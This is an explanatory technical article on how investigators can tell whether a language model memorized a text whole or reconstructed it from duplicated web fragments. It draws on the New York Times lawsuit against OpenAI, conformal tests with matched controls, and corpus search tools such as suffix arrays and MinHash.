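# Did a Language Model Memorize a Text Directly or Reconstruct It from Duplicated Fragments?

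## The question and the ideas it needs

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this by training on an enormous collection of text, and it sometimes reproduces a passage from that text word for word. Researchers call this verbatim memorization. The term covers both passages the model learned from a single document containing the whole passage and passages it pieced together from near-copies, quotations and excerpts on many pages, none of them complete, and the output can look the same in either case.

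The best-known dispute over such outputs is the lawsuit that the New York Times filed in December 2023 against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft for copyright infringement. In an exhibit to the complaint, The New York Times (2023) printed a hundred articles that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had reproduced in large part. For each article, the newspaper gave GPT-4 the first part and set the output beside the rest. Some of these first parts ran to several paragraphs, but one was only seven words long, "Until recently, Hoan Ton-That's greatest hits included", the opening of a 2020 article about the facial recognition company Clearview AI. GPT-4 continued with "an obscure iPhone game" and then the article's next sentences, unchanged. Other matches were less exact. In an article about loans to taxi drivers, GPT-4 dropped the word "signature" from "its signature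 yellow cabs" and skipped two sentences about Mayor Bill de Blasio.

OpenAI (2024) did not deny the matches. It replied that they seemed to come from years-old articles that had "proliferated" on third-party websites, and that memorization is more common when pieces of a text appear on many sites. In a September 2026 brief in a parallel case brought by book authors, OpenAI (2026) explained that a model may be trained on the same much-quoted excerpt hundreds of times from different sources and learn it as a common pattern, as it learns the Gettysburg Address. The New York Times contends in its *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) that the same outputs are evidence of training on unauthorized copies, and that GPT-4's internal numbers now encode many of the articles. Both sides have asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. In *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New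 York Times*, Rijo (2026) reported in early November that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. A third-party website may carry an entire article, and a model that learned the article there still learned it from a complete copy. Only OpenAI's point about quoted excerpts raises the possibility that the model assembled a passage from parts.

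### Four explanations

Suppose a model has produced a passage that exactly matches a known text. **Direct memorization** means the model can do this because its training data included a document containing the whole passage, whether that document came from the publisher's site or a pirate site.

**Reconstruction from fragments** means that a model produces a passage word for word after training only on partial copies of it or near-duplicates (copies that differ from it in a few words). Models can do this. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) deleted every exact copy of certain texts from a training set, trained a new model on what remained, and found that it still produced some of those texts word for word. Other researchers call the ability to assemble text from partly overlapping pieces "mosaic memory",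 as described in *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025).

A model can sometimes produce a passage without having memorized it, because the passage is **predictable**. After a long judicial analysis, for example, a closing formula that grants or denies the motion is easy to guess. The extreme case is template completion, where the model continues an obvious pattern such as a numbered list. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) give the example "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3". Any competent model can supply the next entry, whether or not its training data contained the list. They call this "reconstruction", which differs from reconstructing a text from fragments.

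The last explanation is **copying from the prompt or from a retrieved page**. If the text is already in the model's context, an exact match gives no information about training. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this by telling the open model OLMo 2 32B Instruct to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere. It repeated both kinds equally often. Web search creates the same problem less visibly. When ChatGPT browses, it turns the user's question into a search query, fetches pages and writes an answer with their text in its context. The New York Times therefore complains separately about articles that come out of the model and articles that come out of a search index. OpenAI has acknowledged that it withdrew a ChatGPT feature in July 2023 after learning that the feature could reproduce live web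 content in unintended ways.

An investigator can check for copying by controlling the model's input, and can measure predictability by testing the model on comparable texts that cannot have been in its training data. Direct memorization and reconstruction from fragments are harder to tell apart, because both leave the passage in the model in some form.

### How a model produces a passage

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words encoded as numbers. The training corpus is the text a model learns from, and for current models it contains hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens. During training, the model is given an excerpt and assigns a probability to every possible next token. In OpenAI's example, a model given "drink red wine with" might assign 35 percent to "chicken" and 20 percent to "beef". The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually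 follows, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to make that token slightly more likely. Each further copy of a sentence adjusts the parameters in the same direction again.

As OpenAI stresses, the model contains no file of the sentence after training. But its parameters can make one continuation so probable that all others become very unlikely, which is how *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a law paper, describes memorized text. The paper adds that a model may hold several near-exact versions of a text at once, with differences in punctuation or slight differences in syntax.

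The text that a user supplies is the prompt, and what the model adds is the continuation. The model gives a continuation of n tokens a probability equal to the product of its next-token probabilities, each taken with the prompt and all the earlier tokens in place:

P(continuation | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Whether that continuation appears also depends on how the software picks tokens. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, sometimes from a shortlist of the most likely ones. The difference is large for long passages. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding produces the passage on every attempt, while plain sampling produces it about once in 194 attempts (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). At 0.99 per token, sampling succeeds about 60 percent of the time.

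Perplexity condenses the same probabilities into an average:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 100 percent, and a perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. The perplexity in the example just given is 1.11. Prashanth and colleagues confirmed that models reproduce low-perplexity sequences far more often than others. This finding alone does not identify the cause, because perplexity falls both when a text is easy to guess and when the model has memorized it.

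Liu and colleagues use "completion" for any case in which a model, given the first part of a passage, produces the rest, whatever the reason. Extraction is a completion that investigators have traced to training data the model memorized. This requires a rule for what counts as a member of the training data. Liu and colleagues count a text as a member if it shares at least one run of n tokens with some training document, for an n that the researcher chooses. Cooper and colleagues ask whether the training data contains a version of the text within a set number of small edits.

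### Why web text is full of copies

A training corpus gathered from the web contains many copies of the same text. Software licences, page footers and legal notices appear on millions of sites, and scripture and liturgy are nearly as common. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) tested whether the small model OLMo-2-1B, given the first 25 tokens of documents from its own training data, would produce the next 25. It did so for many documents, and licences and other boilerplate were prominent among them.

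Agencies sell one news story to many papers, readers paste paragraphs into forums, and some sites copy whole articles. In August 2023, The Star's *AI chatbots help web content farms copy work from top publishers* reported that the rating group NewsGuard had found 37 websites carrying text identical to articles from the New York Times, Reuters and CNN. Books spread mostly as quotations in reviews and fan pages. The New York Times counts at least 16 million unique records of its content in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that OpenAI used for training, and more than 66 million records in total, or roughly four for each unique one.

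Developers try to remove repeated text before training. OpenAI says it began doing this with GPT-2 in 2019, added a "fuzzy" method for near-matches with GPT-3, and later began looking for repeated phrases, such as passages that reviewers often quote. A filter that deletes only identical documents would miss excerpts and altered copies. The number of copies in a corpus also doesn't equal the number of times training uses a text, because developers give some sources extra weight. According to the Times, a collection of pages linked from Reddit made up less than 4 percent of the tokens available for GPT-3 but 22 percent of its training mix.

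Complete, clean copies also circulate. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* describes a filing in which the publishers say OpenAI obtained a research corpus of more than 1.8 million Times articles from 1987 to 2007. For an article from those years, a whole copy and many fragments are both plausible sources.

### An invented case

Real corpora are messy, so an invented example helps to keep the possibilities apart. Every figure in it is made up. The passage is 100 tokens long, and the training corpus contains these pages:

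| Pages | Number | Tokens of the passage they carry | Word at token 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article A | 1 | 1 to 100 | the original word |
| Group B | 400 | 1 to 60 | not included |
| Group C | 60 | 45 to 100 | a different word |

Group B might be news aggregators that show the opening of a story, and Group C might be forum posts that all repeat the same slightly altered quotation. With web search off, an investigator gives the model tokens 1 to 50, and the model produces tokens 51 to 100 exactly as they appear in Article A.

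The model could not have copied the continuation from the prompt, which included nothing after token 50. Direct memorization is possible because A contains the whole text. To reconstruct the text, the model would have to switch from B to C. These two groups overlap from token 45 to token 60, so the model could start the continuation with wording that 461 pages share and carry on from token 61 with wording found only in C and A. At token 72, the sixty pages in C have one word and the single page in A has another, and the model produced A's word. That counts in favor of direct memorization from A, unless A's word is the natural choice and C's is a mistake that any fluent writer would correct.

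The case also shows how much membership depends on the rule used to define it. Without Article A, the passage would still be a member under a rule that requires 50 shared tokens, because each page in Group B shares 60, but not under a rule that requires all 100. Within the continuation, the longest shared run on any page other than Article A is 28 tokens, from 73 to 100.

### Why the answer matters

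How to fix a privacy leak depends on where the model got the information. If a model reveals someone's address because one leaked file contained it, leaving that file out of the training data should stop the leak, but if the details came from scattered postings, removing any one of them won't be enough.

In copyright cases, an output may infringe whatever its source, but the source helps show what else the developer copied. According to PPC Land, the publishers suing OpenAI seek separate findings on acquisition and training, and a passage that many people had quoted is weaker evidence that OpenAI used the whole article. Memorized passages also seem to be rare in everyday use. OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that the company's expert found 24 verbatim matches in 20 million ChatGPT conversations.

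Benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do, lose their value if the answers were in the training data. Developers look for this contamination by searching for text that appears in both the training data and the benchmark. Liu and colleagues note that OpenAI checked for shared runs of 50 characters for GPT-4, and Meta checked for shared runs of eight tokens for Llama 3. A model can still learn a test question from altered copies that these searches miss.

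Unlearning, or removing data from a finished model, runs into the same difficulty. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* describes tests of three unlearning methods on 90 memorized sequences. Altered prompts brought back 10 to 15 more tokens of the text that was supposed to be forgotten. In the invented case, removing only Article A would leave 460 pages of the passage untouched.

### When both histories are true

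In the invented case, the model trained on the whole document and all the fragments, and each may have contributed. Stanford AI Lab gives a real example of how misleading a single source can be. Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose training data is public, completed a list of medical abbreviations that occurs exactly once in that data. This looks like memorization from one reading, but a version of the model saved before training reached that document produced the same text.

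They also inserted chosen sequences into training at controlled rates. Verbatim memorization required a fair amount of repetition, later versions of a model memorized more than earlier ones, and sequences to which the model already assigned high probability were easier to memorize. So a model may memorize a document that occurs once only because other pages have already made most of its wording probable. If so, Groups B and C would have taught the model nearly everything in the passage, and Article A would have needed to teach it only one word.

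We can separate these contributions with a counterfactual question. What would the model have produced if its training had left out the article A, or the fragments B and C? If it would still produce the passage in both cases, either source was enough on its own. If it would produce the passage in neither case, it needed both the article and the fragments.

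## First step: ruling out a lucky guess

A model's output can match a known text word for word even if the model did not memorize it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives a simple example. A chatbot that is given the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and told to repeat it will do so because it follows instructions, whether or not it trained on the book.

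Cooper and colleagues' repetition experiment on OLMo 2 32B Instruct shows how misleading such matches can be. The model exactly copied 70.1 percent of the passages from its training data and 70.6 percent of the passages from outside it. If the researchers had tested only the training passages, they could have reported extracting 70 percent of them.

Cooper and colleagues recount that Nicholas Carlini and co-authors, who published the first study of extraction from a large language model in 2021, noted in a footnote that a prompt telling the model to repeat a text would make any text extractable under their definition. They avoided this by using only short prompts, but some lucky matches remained, because a model will also continue a count from 1 to 100, or an endlessly repeated "I love you", with high probability. They filtered out such text by checking how easily a smaller model could predict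 it or an ordinary compression program could compress it.

### Comparing with text the model has never seen

A more general remedy is to run the same procedure on text that the model cannot have memorized, usually material published after its training data ended. Researchers call this a negative control. If the control texts also resemble the passage in question, they are matched controls, and the model's success with them indicates how much of the passage it could have produced by guessing. Earlier studies used such comparisons as informal checks. Cooper and colleagues turned them into a conformal test, which has a stated error rate and relies only on how a score ranks among other scores.

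The investigator first settles on the model, decoding method, prompts, score and acceptable error rate. The score is normally the probability that the model, given the passage's opening, produces its continuation. To compute it, software feeds the true text to the model and multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to each token of the continuation. Because this requires no sampling, even a continuation with a one-in-a-million chance gets an exact score.

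The investigator then scores the passage under test, called the candidate, and N matched controls, and calculates

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

The 1 in the numerator counts the candidate itself. If the model never trained on the candidate, the candidate's score comes from the same distribution as the control scores. It is then equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 scores, so its chance of landing in the top 1 percent is at most 1 percent. A candidate that does land there is either a rare accident or a text the model learned.

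In the invented case, the investigator gave the model tokens 1 to 50 of a newspaper passage and received tokens 51 to 100. Suppose the investigator now collects 999 articles that the same newspaper published after the model's training data ended, cuts each to 100 tokens in the same way, and accepts a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Three of the 999 controls score at least as high as the candidate. Then

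p = (1 + 3) / (999 + 1) = 0.004

This is below 0.01, so the investigator can claim memorization.

The same rule can be stated as a score threshold. The candidate passes if it scores higher than the K-th highest control, where K is the accepted error rate times N + 1, rounded down to a whole number. Here, K is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. If nine controls score at or above the candidate, p is exactly 0.010 and it passes, but if ten do, p is 0.011 and it fails. A candidate that ties with the tenth-highest control also fails, because the formula counts ties against it.

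The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. Even a candidate that scores higher than all 999 controls has a p-value of 0.001. At an error rate of 0.05 percent, K would be 0 and no score could support a claim. That rate requires at least 1,999 controls.

A p of 0.004 means that unseen text of the same kind would rank this high about four times in a thousand, not that there is a 0.4 percent chance that the passage was absent from the training data. The 1 percent error rate is an average over all the sets of controls the investigator could have drawn. For any one set of 999 independent controls, the true rate will usually lie between about 0.5 and 1.7 percent. Failing the test is not evidence against memorization, because a different prompt might bring the passage out.

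### What the controls must have in common with the candidate

The calculation assumes that the scores are exchangeable, meaning that if the model had never seen the candidate, swapping its score with any control's would leave the joint distribution of the scores unchanged. The scores need not follow a bell curve, and the controls need not be independent of one another. But the investigator must choose the controls by the rule that would have picked the candidate, match them to the candidate in source, format, length and anything else that affects the score, and use the same prompts and scoring for both.

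Using controls of the same kind as the candidate matters most when the text is easy to guess, as with Prashanth and colleagues' list of hexadecimal numbers. If the controls were 999 newspaper paragraphs, the next 50 tokens of such a list would probably outscore nearly all of them, and the investigator would wrongly claim memorization. Compared with 999 new lists of the same kind, the list would look ordinary. The "repeat after me" prompt needs no special rule against it, because it raises the controls' scores as much as the candidate's and so gives the candidate no advantage.

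Closely matched control texts do not always exist. Arthur Conan Doyle will never write another Sherlock Holmes story, so nobody can compare a Holmes story with unseen text by the same author. Cooper and colleagues suggest using other mysteries, or English prose in general, and qualifying the claim accordingly. If these looser controls are harder to guess than the candidate text, the threshold will be too low and the real error rate will be higher than the stated one.

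The error rate also applies to each candidate separately. At 1 percent, someone who tests 5,000 articles that the model never saw will flag about 50 of them, and an exhibit of only those 50 would look alarming. The standard protection, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted error rate by the number of candidates. With 999 controls, it can hold the chance of any false claim to 5 percent for at most 50 candidates. Cooper and colleagues calculate that holding that chance to 0.1 percent for 5,000 candidates would take about five million controls. A less demanding method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false claims among all claims made.

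### Short passages and long ones

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to Wikipedia, using the base version of OLMo 2 32B, which was not trained to follow instructions. Its training corpus is public, so they knew what it contained. Their candidates were 5,000 passages from entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ended, and their controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. They prompted the model with 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 10 tokens exactly, then repeated the check with the next 50.

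With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 377 of the training passages, or 7.54 percent. Greedy decoding allows only two scores, 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else, so every reproduced candidate ties with every reproduced control. The model reproduced 91 controls, which gives any match a p of (1 + 91) / 5,001, or 1.84 percent, and the error rate cannot go lower. This is about 24 percent of the rate for training passages, so roughly a quarter of the matches could be lucky guesses that a study without controls would have attributed to memorization. The comparison cannot identify which matches were guesses. At an accepted error rate of 1 percent, none of the 377 would count as evidence on its own.

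With 50-token continuations, the model reproduced only 0.74 percent of the training passages, but the estimated rate of chance matches fell to 0.04 percent. A 50-token match is therefore much rarer than a 10-token match and much stronger evidence against a lucky guess. The 0.04 percent estimate came from a single control, however, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

Cooper and colleagues also tried every length from 1 to 50 tokens. The model guessed the next token correctly for 65 percent of the training passages and 58 percent of the controls. The gap was widest at three tokens, about 10 percentage points, but at that length the model still guessed correctly for about 22 percent of the controls.

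Using probabilities as scores shows the effect of length more precisely. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the threshold is the fifth-highest of the 5,000 control scores. For 10-token continuations it was 0.95, which a continuation reaches if the model gives each token a probability of about 0.995. For 50-token continuations it was about 0.0000089, which corresponds to about 0.79 per token. Ordinary unseen prose almost never stays that predictable for 50 tokens in a row. After subtracting the error rate, Cooper and colleagues could attribute 2.64 percent of the 50-token continuations to memorization, against 1.06 percent of the 10-token ones, although the raw match rate was higher for the 10-token ones.

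Even 2.64 percent is an underestimate, because the model had seen some of the controls in training. Wikipedia entries dated 2024 can reuse older text, and a check found training text in 12 of the 5,000 controls. Ten of the 12 ranked near the top, where they raised the threshold and made the test more cautious. At the strictest setting, where the highest-ranked control alone sets the threshold, removing all 12 increased the estimate from 0.44 percent to 3.06 percent. Poorly matched controls, however, can make the test too lenient.

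These results support the field's usual minimum match, which Cooper describes as 50 tokens, or about 37 English words. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which Cooper's note criticizes, counts much shorter matches. It reports that fine-tuned models, meaning models given additional training on a small set of texts, can reproduce up to 85 to 90 percent of some copyrighted books. These figures combine all matches of five or more words across 100 outputs for each excerpt. A model could produce a five-word phrase like "two cups on the table" by chance.

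The prompts make the problem worse because each contains a detailed plot summary of the excerpt. Cooper invents a case in which the summary mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a trip down to the marsh. A capable model could easily arrange these into an eight-word phrase that also occurs in the book. The paper discards five-word sequences that appear in both prompt and output, but this filter misses words scattered through the summary. In 24 of its 243 combinations of book and model, the paper reports coverage of 20 to 51 percent even though no output matched its own excerpt for more than 20 words in a row.

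Despite this objection, Cooper accepts the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, as genuine extraction. The paper does not include a run of the whole procedure on books published after training, which would have measured how much coverage a model can achieve by guessing. Leakage is a much weaker explanation for the Clearview article in the New York Times exhibit, because the prompt was only seven words long.

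A long match doesn't by itself rule out a lucky guess, because a model can count upward for 50 tokens, or 500, without having memorized anything. The 50-token convention works for ordinary prose because such prose is hard to guess, and researchers use matched controls to check whether a particular text is too. For a single book, which has no population of passages to sample from, Cooper and colleagues use a later book by the same author as the control.

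### Two other ways to rule out a guess

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a method that requires no unseen text. Their example is the prompt "The murder was committed by", which a model may well complete with "John Doe". Even if this exact sentence was in the training data, the model may choose the name only because it is a common placeholder. Their metric therefore compares the probability of a continuation s after its own opening p with its average probability after other openings, P(s). A sequence counts as memorized only if

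P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The first condition ensures the model is reasonably likely to produce the continuation. For 50-token continuations, m is 0.0001. The second condition excludes continuations that are likely after almost any opening. Tiwari and colleagues estimate P(s) from 5,000 openings drawn at random from the training data. They set n to the average ratio for stock sentences such as "Thank you for your time and consideration".

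For the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, 55 to 90 percent of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. Failures were most common for names four tokens long, many of which belonged to well-known people and places. They also tested 1,000 sequences that each occur exactly once in a public training corpus. About 40 percent of those the models were likely to produce also failed the second condition. This fits the Pythia example, in which a model could complete a list of abbreviations before it had trained on the list's only copy.

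To check the metric, Tiwari and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia text, then retrained them with each of 50 chosen sequences left out in turn. The ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with the drop in performance from removing a sequence. That is good agreement for a method that needs so little compute, but 50 sequences in small models are a limited test. The researchers describe the ratio as a way to rank sequences and acknowledge that their choice of n does not guarantee any particular false-positive rate.

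A more basic problem is that P(s) measures how common a continuation is in general, not how easy it is to guess from its own opening. The next entry in a hexadecimal list is extremely unlikely after a random paragraph but obvious after the previous entry, so its ratio is huge even if the model is only following the pattern. Similarly, in one of the metric's own top-scoring examples, the continuation is "South Atlantic Sea Zone" and the prompt already contains "Sea Zone". Matched controls with the same format would expose both cases. The prior-aware metric is more useful for finding names and stock phrases that are popular everywhere. It needs no text from after the cutoff, but it does need openings drawn from a sample of the training data or something very like it.

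In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024) search for the shortest prompt that makes a model produce a given text. They divide the length of the text by the length of the prompt, both in tokens, and count a ratio above 1 as memorization. They reason that if a short prompt can make the model produce a longer text, the model must have stored the rest. The prompts are usually gibberish. A search program starts with five random tokens and changes them until the model produces the text, then tries a shorter prompt. If no prompt of that length works, it tries a longer one.

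This definition excludes simple "repeat after me" prompts, which are longer than the text they repeat. Schwarzschild and colleagues also ran controls on the Pythia models, and their program found no shorter prompt for any of 100 random token strings or for sentences from Associated Press articles published after the models were trained. With Pythia 1.4B, it found shorter prompts for almost half of a set of famous quotations. News sentences are not a close match for famous quotations, though, and the paper has no such controls for the other models it tests.

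Cooper and colleagues made a closer comparison on Llama 2 13B. They found a 14-token prompt that produced the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's 17-token line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", for a ratio of 1.21. They also found a 22-token prompt that produced a 23-token remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson about imagining the worst and then acting, for a ratio of 1.05. Brunson made the remark during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training ended, so the model cannot have memorized it.

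The Brunson quotation passed by only one token, and it did so after a change to the method. Prompts that the original program marked as successful often failed to produce the text, so Cooper and colleagues accepted any prompt that gave the text an average probability of at least 0.9 per token. One quotation cannot establish an error rate, but it shows that a ratio above 1 is possible without memorization. This can happen because the prompt may contain part of the text. The Brunson prompt includes several of his own words, among them "allowed", "worst" and "scenario", and Schwarzschild and colleagues' four-token prompt for "To be or not to be, that is the question" contains "TOBE". The Gretzky line may well be memorized, but the ratio alone cannot establish it.

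### What a passing score leaves open

Suppose the newspaper passage in the invented case passes the conformal test. The investigator can then conclude that the model learned the passage from its training data, but not that the data contained the exact passage. Cooper and colleagues' rule for membership tolerates a few edits, so the training data may have contained only a near-duplicate.

The sixty forum posts in Group C contain tokens 45 to 100 with one word changed. If the investigator allows one edit, those posts alone make the continuation a member, even if Article A is missing from the corpus. A model trained only on the posts might give the original word at token 72 a low probability, but this would hardly affect the result. If the model gave that word a probability of 0.01 and each of the other 49 tokens a probability of 0.99, the continuation would score about 0.006, more than 600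 times the 50-token threshold in the Wikipedia experiment.

Smaller fragments can also cause a false positive. Suppose some pages contained tokens 51 to 75, others contained tokens 70 to 100, and no page came close to containing the whole continuation. Under the rule, the continuation would not be a member, but a model that joined the pieces could give it a very high score, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the corpus contained it. The 1 percent guarantee does not cover this case. It applies to unseen texts that resemble the controls, and a newly published article does not usually have pieces of itself scattered through older training data. Cooper and colleagues disagree with Liu and colleagues about whether text learned from near-duplicates counts as unseen, but the score is the same either way. An investigator who wants to know whether the model learned from Article A or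 from the forum posts must find out which of those pages were in the corpus.

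## Second step: searching the training data for the passage and its pieces

An investigator needs to search the model's training corpus for pages that contain the whole passage, part of it, or a version with a few words changed. For most commercial models, only the developer can do this, but the OLMo and Pythia corpora are public, so anyone can search them.

### Exact search

Reading through trillions of tokens for every query would take far too long, so search programs index the corpus in advance, usually with a suffix array. A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the text, and the array lists the starting positions of all suffixes, sorted by the alphabetical order of the suffixes. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) uses the word "banana" as an example. Its sorted suffixes are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana",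 "na" and "nana", which start at letters 6, 4, 2, 1, 5 and 3. Suffixes that begin with the same string form a single block in the list. Two neighboring suffixes begin with "ana", so "ana" occurs twice. To find the block, a program looks at the middle of the list, checks whether the string belongs before or after that point, and repeats this on the remaining half. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 41 halvings are enough.

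*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses suffix arrays to search corpora of this size. The index needs seven bytes per token, two for the token and five for the position. One machine built the index for 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days, and the program can count any string in less than 20 milliseconds on average. A later version, *Infini-gram mini* (2025), shrinks the index to 0.44 times the size of the text but takes longer to retrieve documents.

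Both programs find only exact matches, so their counts are minimums. They miss a reprint that uses curly quotation marks instead of straight ones, for example, because its tokens differ. Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, took twelve spans from six well-known novels, lengthened each from 6 words to 40, and counted them in the OLMo 2 corpus. Most kept the same count at every length. A few lost about nine-tenths of their copies somewhere past 25 words, where editions begin to differ in formatting, and one fell to zero by the tenth word. A search for a 140-word paragraph typically returned zero, although the novels were certainly in the corpus. Because a server that is down also returns nothing, Nik Khah began every batch of queries with "It is a truth universally acknowledged" and rejected the batch if that returned zero.

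The same number of tokens can also mean noticeably different amounts of text, depending on the tokenizer. Infini-gram mainly uses the Llama 2 tokenizer, and *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) notes that some sequences of 64 OLMo 2 tokens are only 46 Llama 2 tokens long.

### Laying the matches over the passage

The investigator wants the longest spans of the passage that occur in the corpus. A 100-token passage contains 5,050 spans, but *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that finds the longest matches with one search per token. The tool compares an OLMo model's answer with the model's full training data, which for OLMo 2 32B Instruct is 4.6 trillion tokens.

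From each position in the answer, the program searches for all the remaining text. If the corpus does not contain it, the search ends at the point in the sorted list where that text would belong. The longest partial match is always at the start of one of the two neighboring entries. In "banana", a search for "anab" ends between "ana" and "anana", and the longest match with either is "ana". The program then discards every span that lies inside a longer one. Finding the spans and fetching their documents took about 4.5 seconds for answers averaging 458 tokens.

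In the invented case, this procedure returns one span, tokens 1 to 100, and one page, Article A. The result is correct, but the program has discarded every shorter span, and with them the other 460 pages. To see those pages, the investigator must exclude Article A and search again:

| Search starts at token | Longest match outside Article A ends at | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 44 | 60 | Group B |
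| 45 to 71 | 71 | Group C |
| 72 | no match | none |
| 73 to 100 | 100 | Group C |

Three spans remain, covering tokens 1 to 60, 45 to 71 and 73 to 100. They are 60, 27 and 28 tokens long, and the first two overlap by 16 tokens. None of them covers token 72, so among these pages only Article A could have supplied the original word there.

In a real corpus, a few words around token 72 would match some unrelated page by chance, so the gap would not look empty. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, measured such matches using thousands of short sentences that do not occur in three public corpora. The longest matching span in each sentence averaged 6.5 to 8 tokens, and the longest of all was 49. An eight-token match across the gap could therefore easily be due to chance.

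OLMoTrace was designed for readers of chatbot answers, not for this kind of search. Its spans cannot continue past the end of a sentence, so a copied paragraph appears as several matches. It also merges overlapping spans into one highlight, so without Article A it would highlight tokens 1 to 71 as a single stretch, although no remaining page contains that stretch. Barmina and colleagues' version, SimpleTrace, lets spans cross sentence boundaries and merges them only if the merged text also occurs in the corpus. Both programs fetch at most ten documents per span, so an investigator would see ten of Group B's 400 pages.

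Counting short windows gives more detail. Suppose the investigator slides a 10-token window along the passage and counts how often the text in each window appears in the whole corpus, including Article A. The count is 401 for windows that start at tokens 1 to 44, and 461 for the next seven, which all the pages share. It drops to 61 once the window extends past token 60, where Group B ends. It then drops to 1 for the ten windows that include token 72, and returns to 61 after that.

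### Copies with small changes

Exact search finds the forum quotation only as two fragments, one on each side of the changed word, and the investigator may not notice that both come from the same sixty posts. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) searches trillion-token corpora while allowing for substituted, inserted and deleted words, so it can find such a quotation in one piece.

Copied code often has renamed variables, which break exact matches wherever they appear. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues handle this in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) with winnowing, an older plagiarism-detection method. It cuts the code into overlapping pieces of five characters, converts each piece into a number with a fixed formula called a hash function, and keeps the smallest number in every run of four. Two files that share at least eight consecutive characters will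 always share at least one of these numbers. Comparing a snippet with billions of files this way would be slow, so Gurioli and colleagues first use a neural network to pick the 100 most similar files.

To compare whole documents, developers usually measure how many short word sequences they share. The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of sequences found in both, divided by the number found in either:

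J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

The sentences "the storm closed the harbor for two days" (X) and "the storm closed the harbor for three days" (Y) contain nine distinct pairs of neighboring words between them and share five, so J = 5/9, or about 0.56.

Computing this for every two documents in a large corpus is impossible. MinHash estimates it from a short signature of each document. A hash function gives every word pair a number, and each document keeps only its smallest. The nine pairs below have made-up numbers from three hash functions:

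| Word pair | Found in | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the storm | both | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| storm closed | both | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| closed the | both | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| the harbor | both | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| harbor for | both | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| for two | X | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| two days | X | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| for three | Y | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| three days | Y | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Smallest in X** | | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Smallest in Y** | | 1 | 1 | 1 |

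The smallest numbers agree for hash 1 and hash 3, which gives an estimate of 2/3. Each of the nine pairs is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the two sentences agree exactly when that pair is one of the five they share, so the chance of agreement is 5/9. With hundreds of hash functions, the estimate comes close to 5/9.

Lee and colleagues used sequences of five tokens and 9,000 hash values per document, arranged in 450 groups of 20. Two documents become a candidate pair if all 20 values agree in at least one group. For documents with similarity s, the probability of this is

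1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

which is 99.5 percent at a similarity of 0.8, about 30 percent at 0.7 and only 0.04 percent at 0.5. They then checked each candidate pair with edit distance, the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Dividing by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives the edit similarity, and they accepted pairs above 0.8.

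The edit similarity score depends on which stretches the investigator compares. The forum quotation differs from tokens 45 to 100 of the passage by one word in 56, a similarity of 0.98. It also lacks the first 44 tokens, so its similarity to the full passage is 0.55.

### Deciding what counts as a member

Without Article A, the passage would still be a member under an "any shared 50 tokens" rule because of Group B. A stricter "all windows" rule requires the corpus to contain all 51 of the passage's 50-token windows. Group B's pages contain the first eleven, and Group C's posts contain none because the altered word interrupts them. The other 40 occur only in Article A, so without it the passage would not be a member under this rule.

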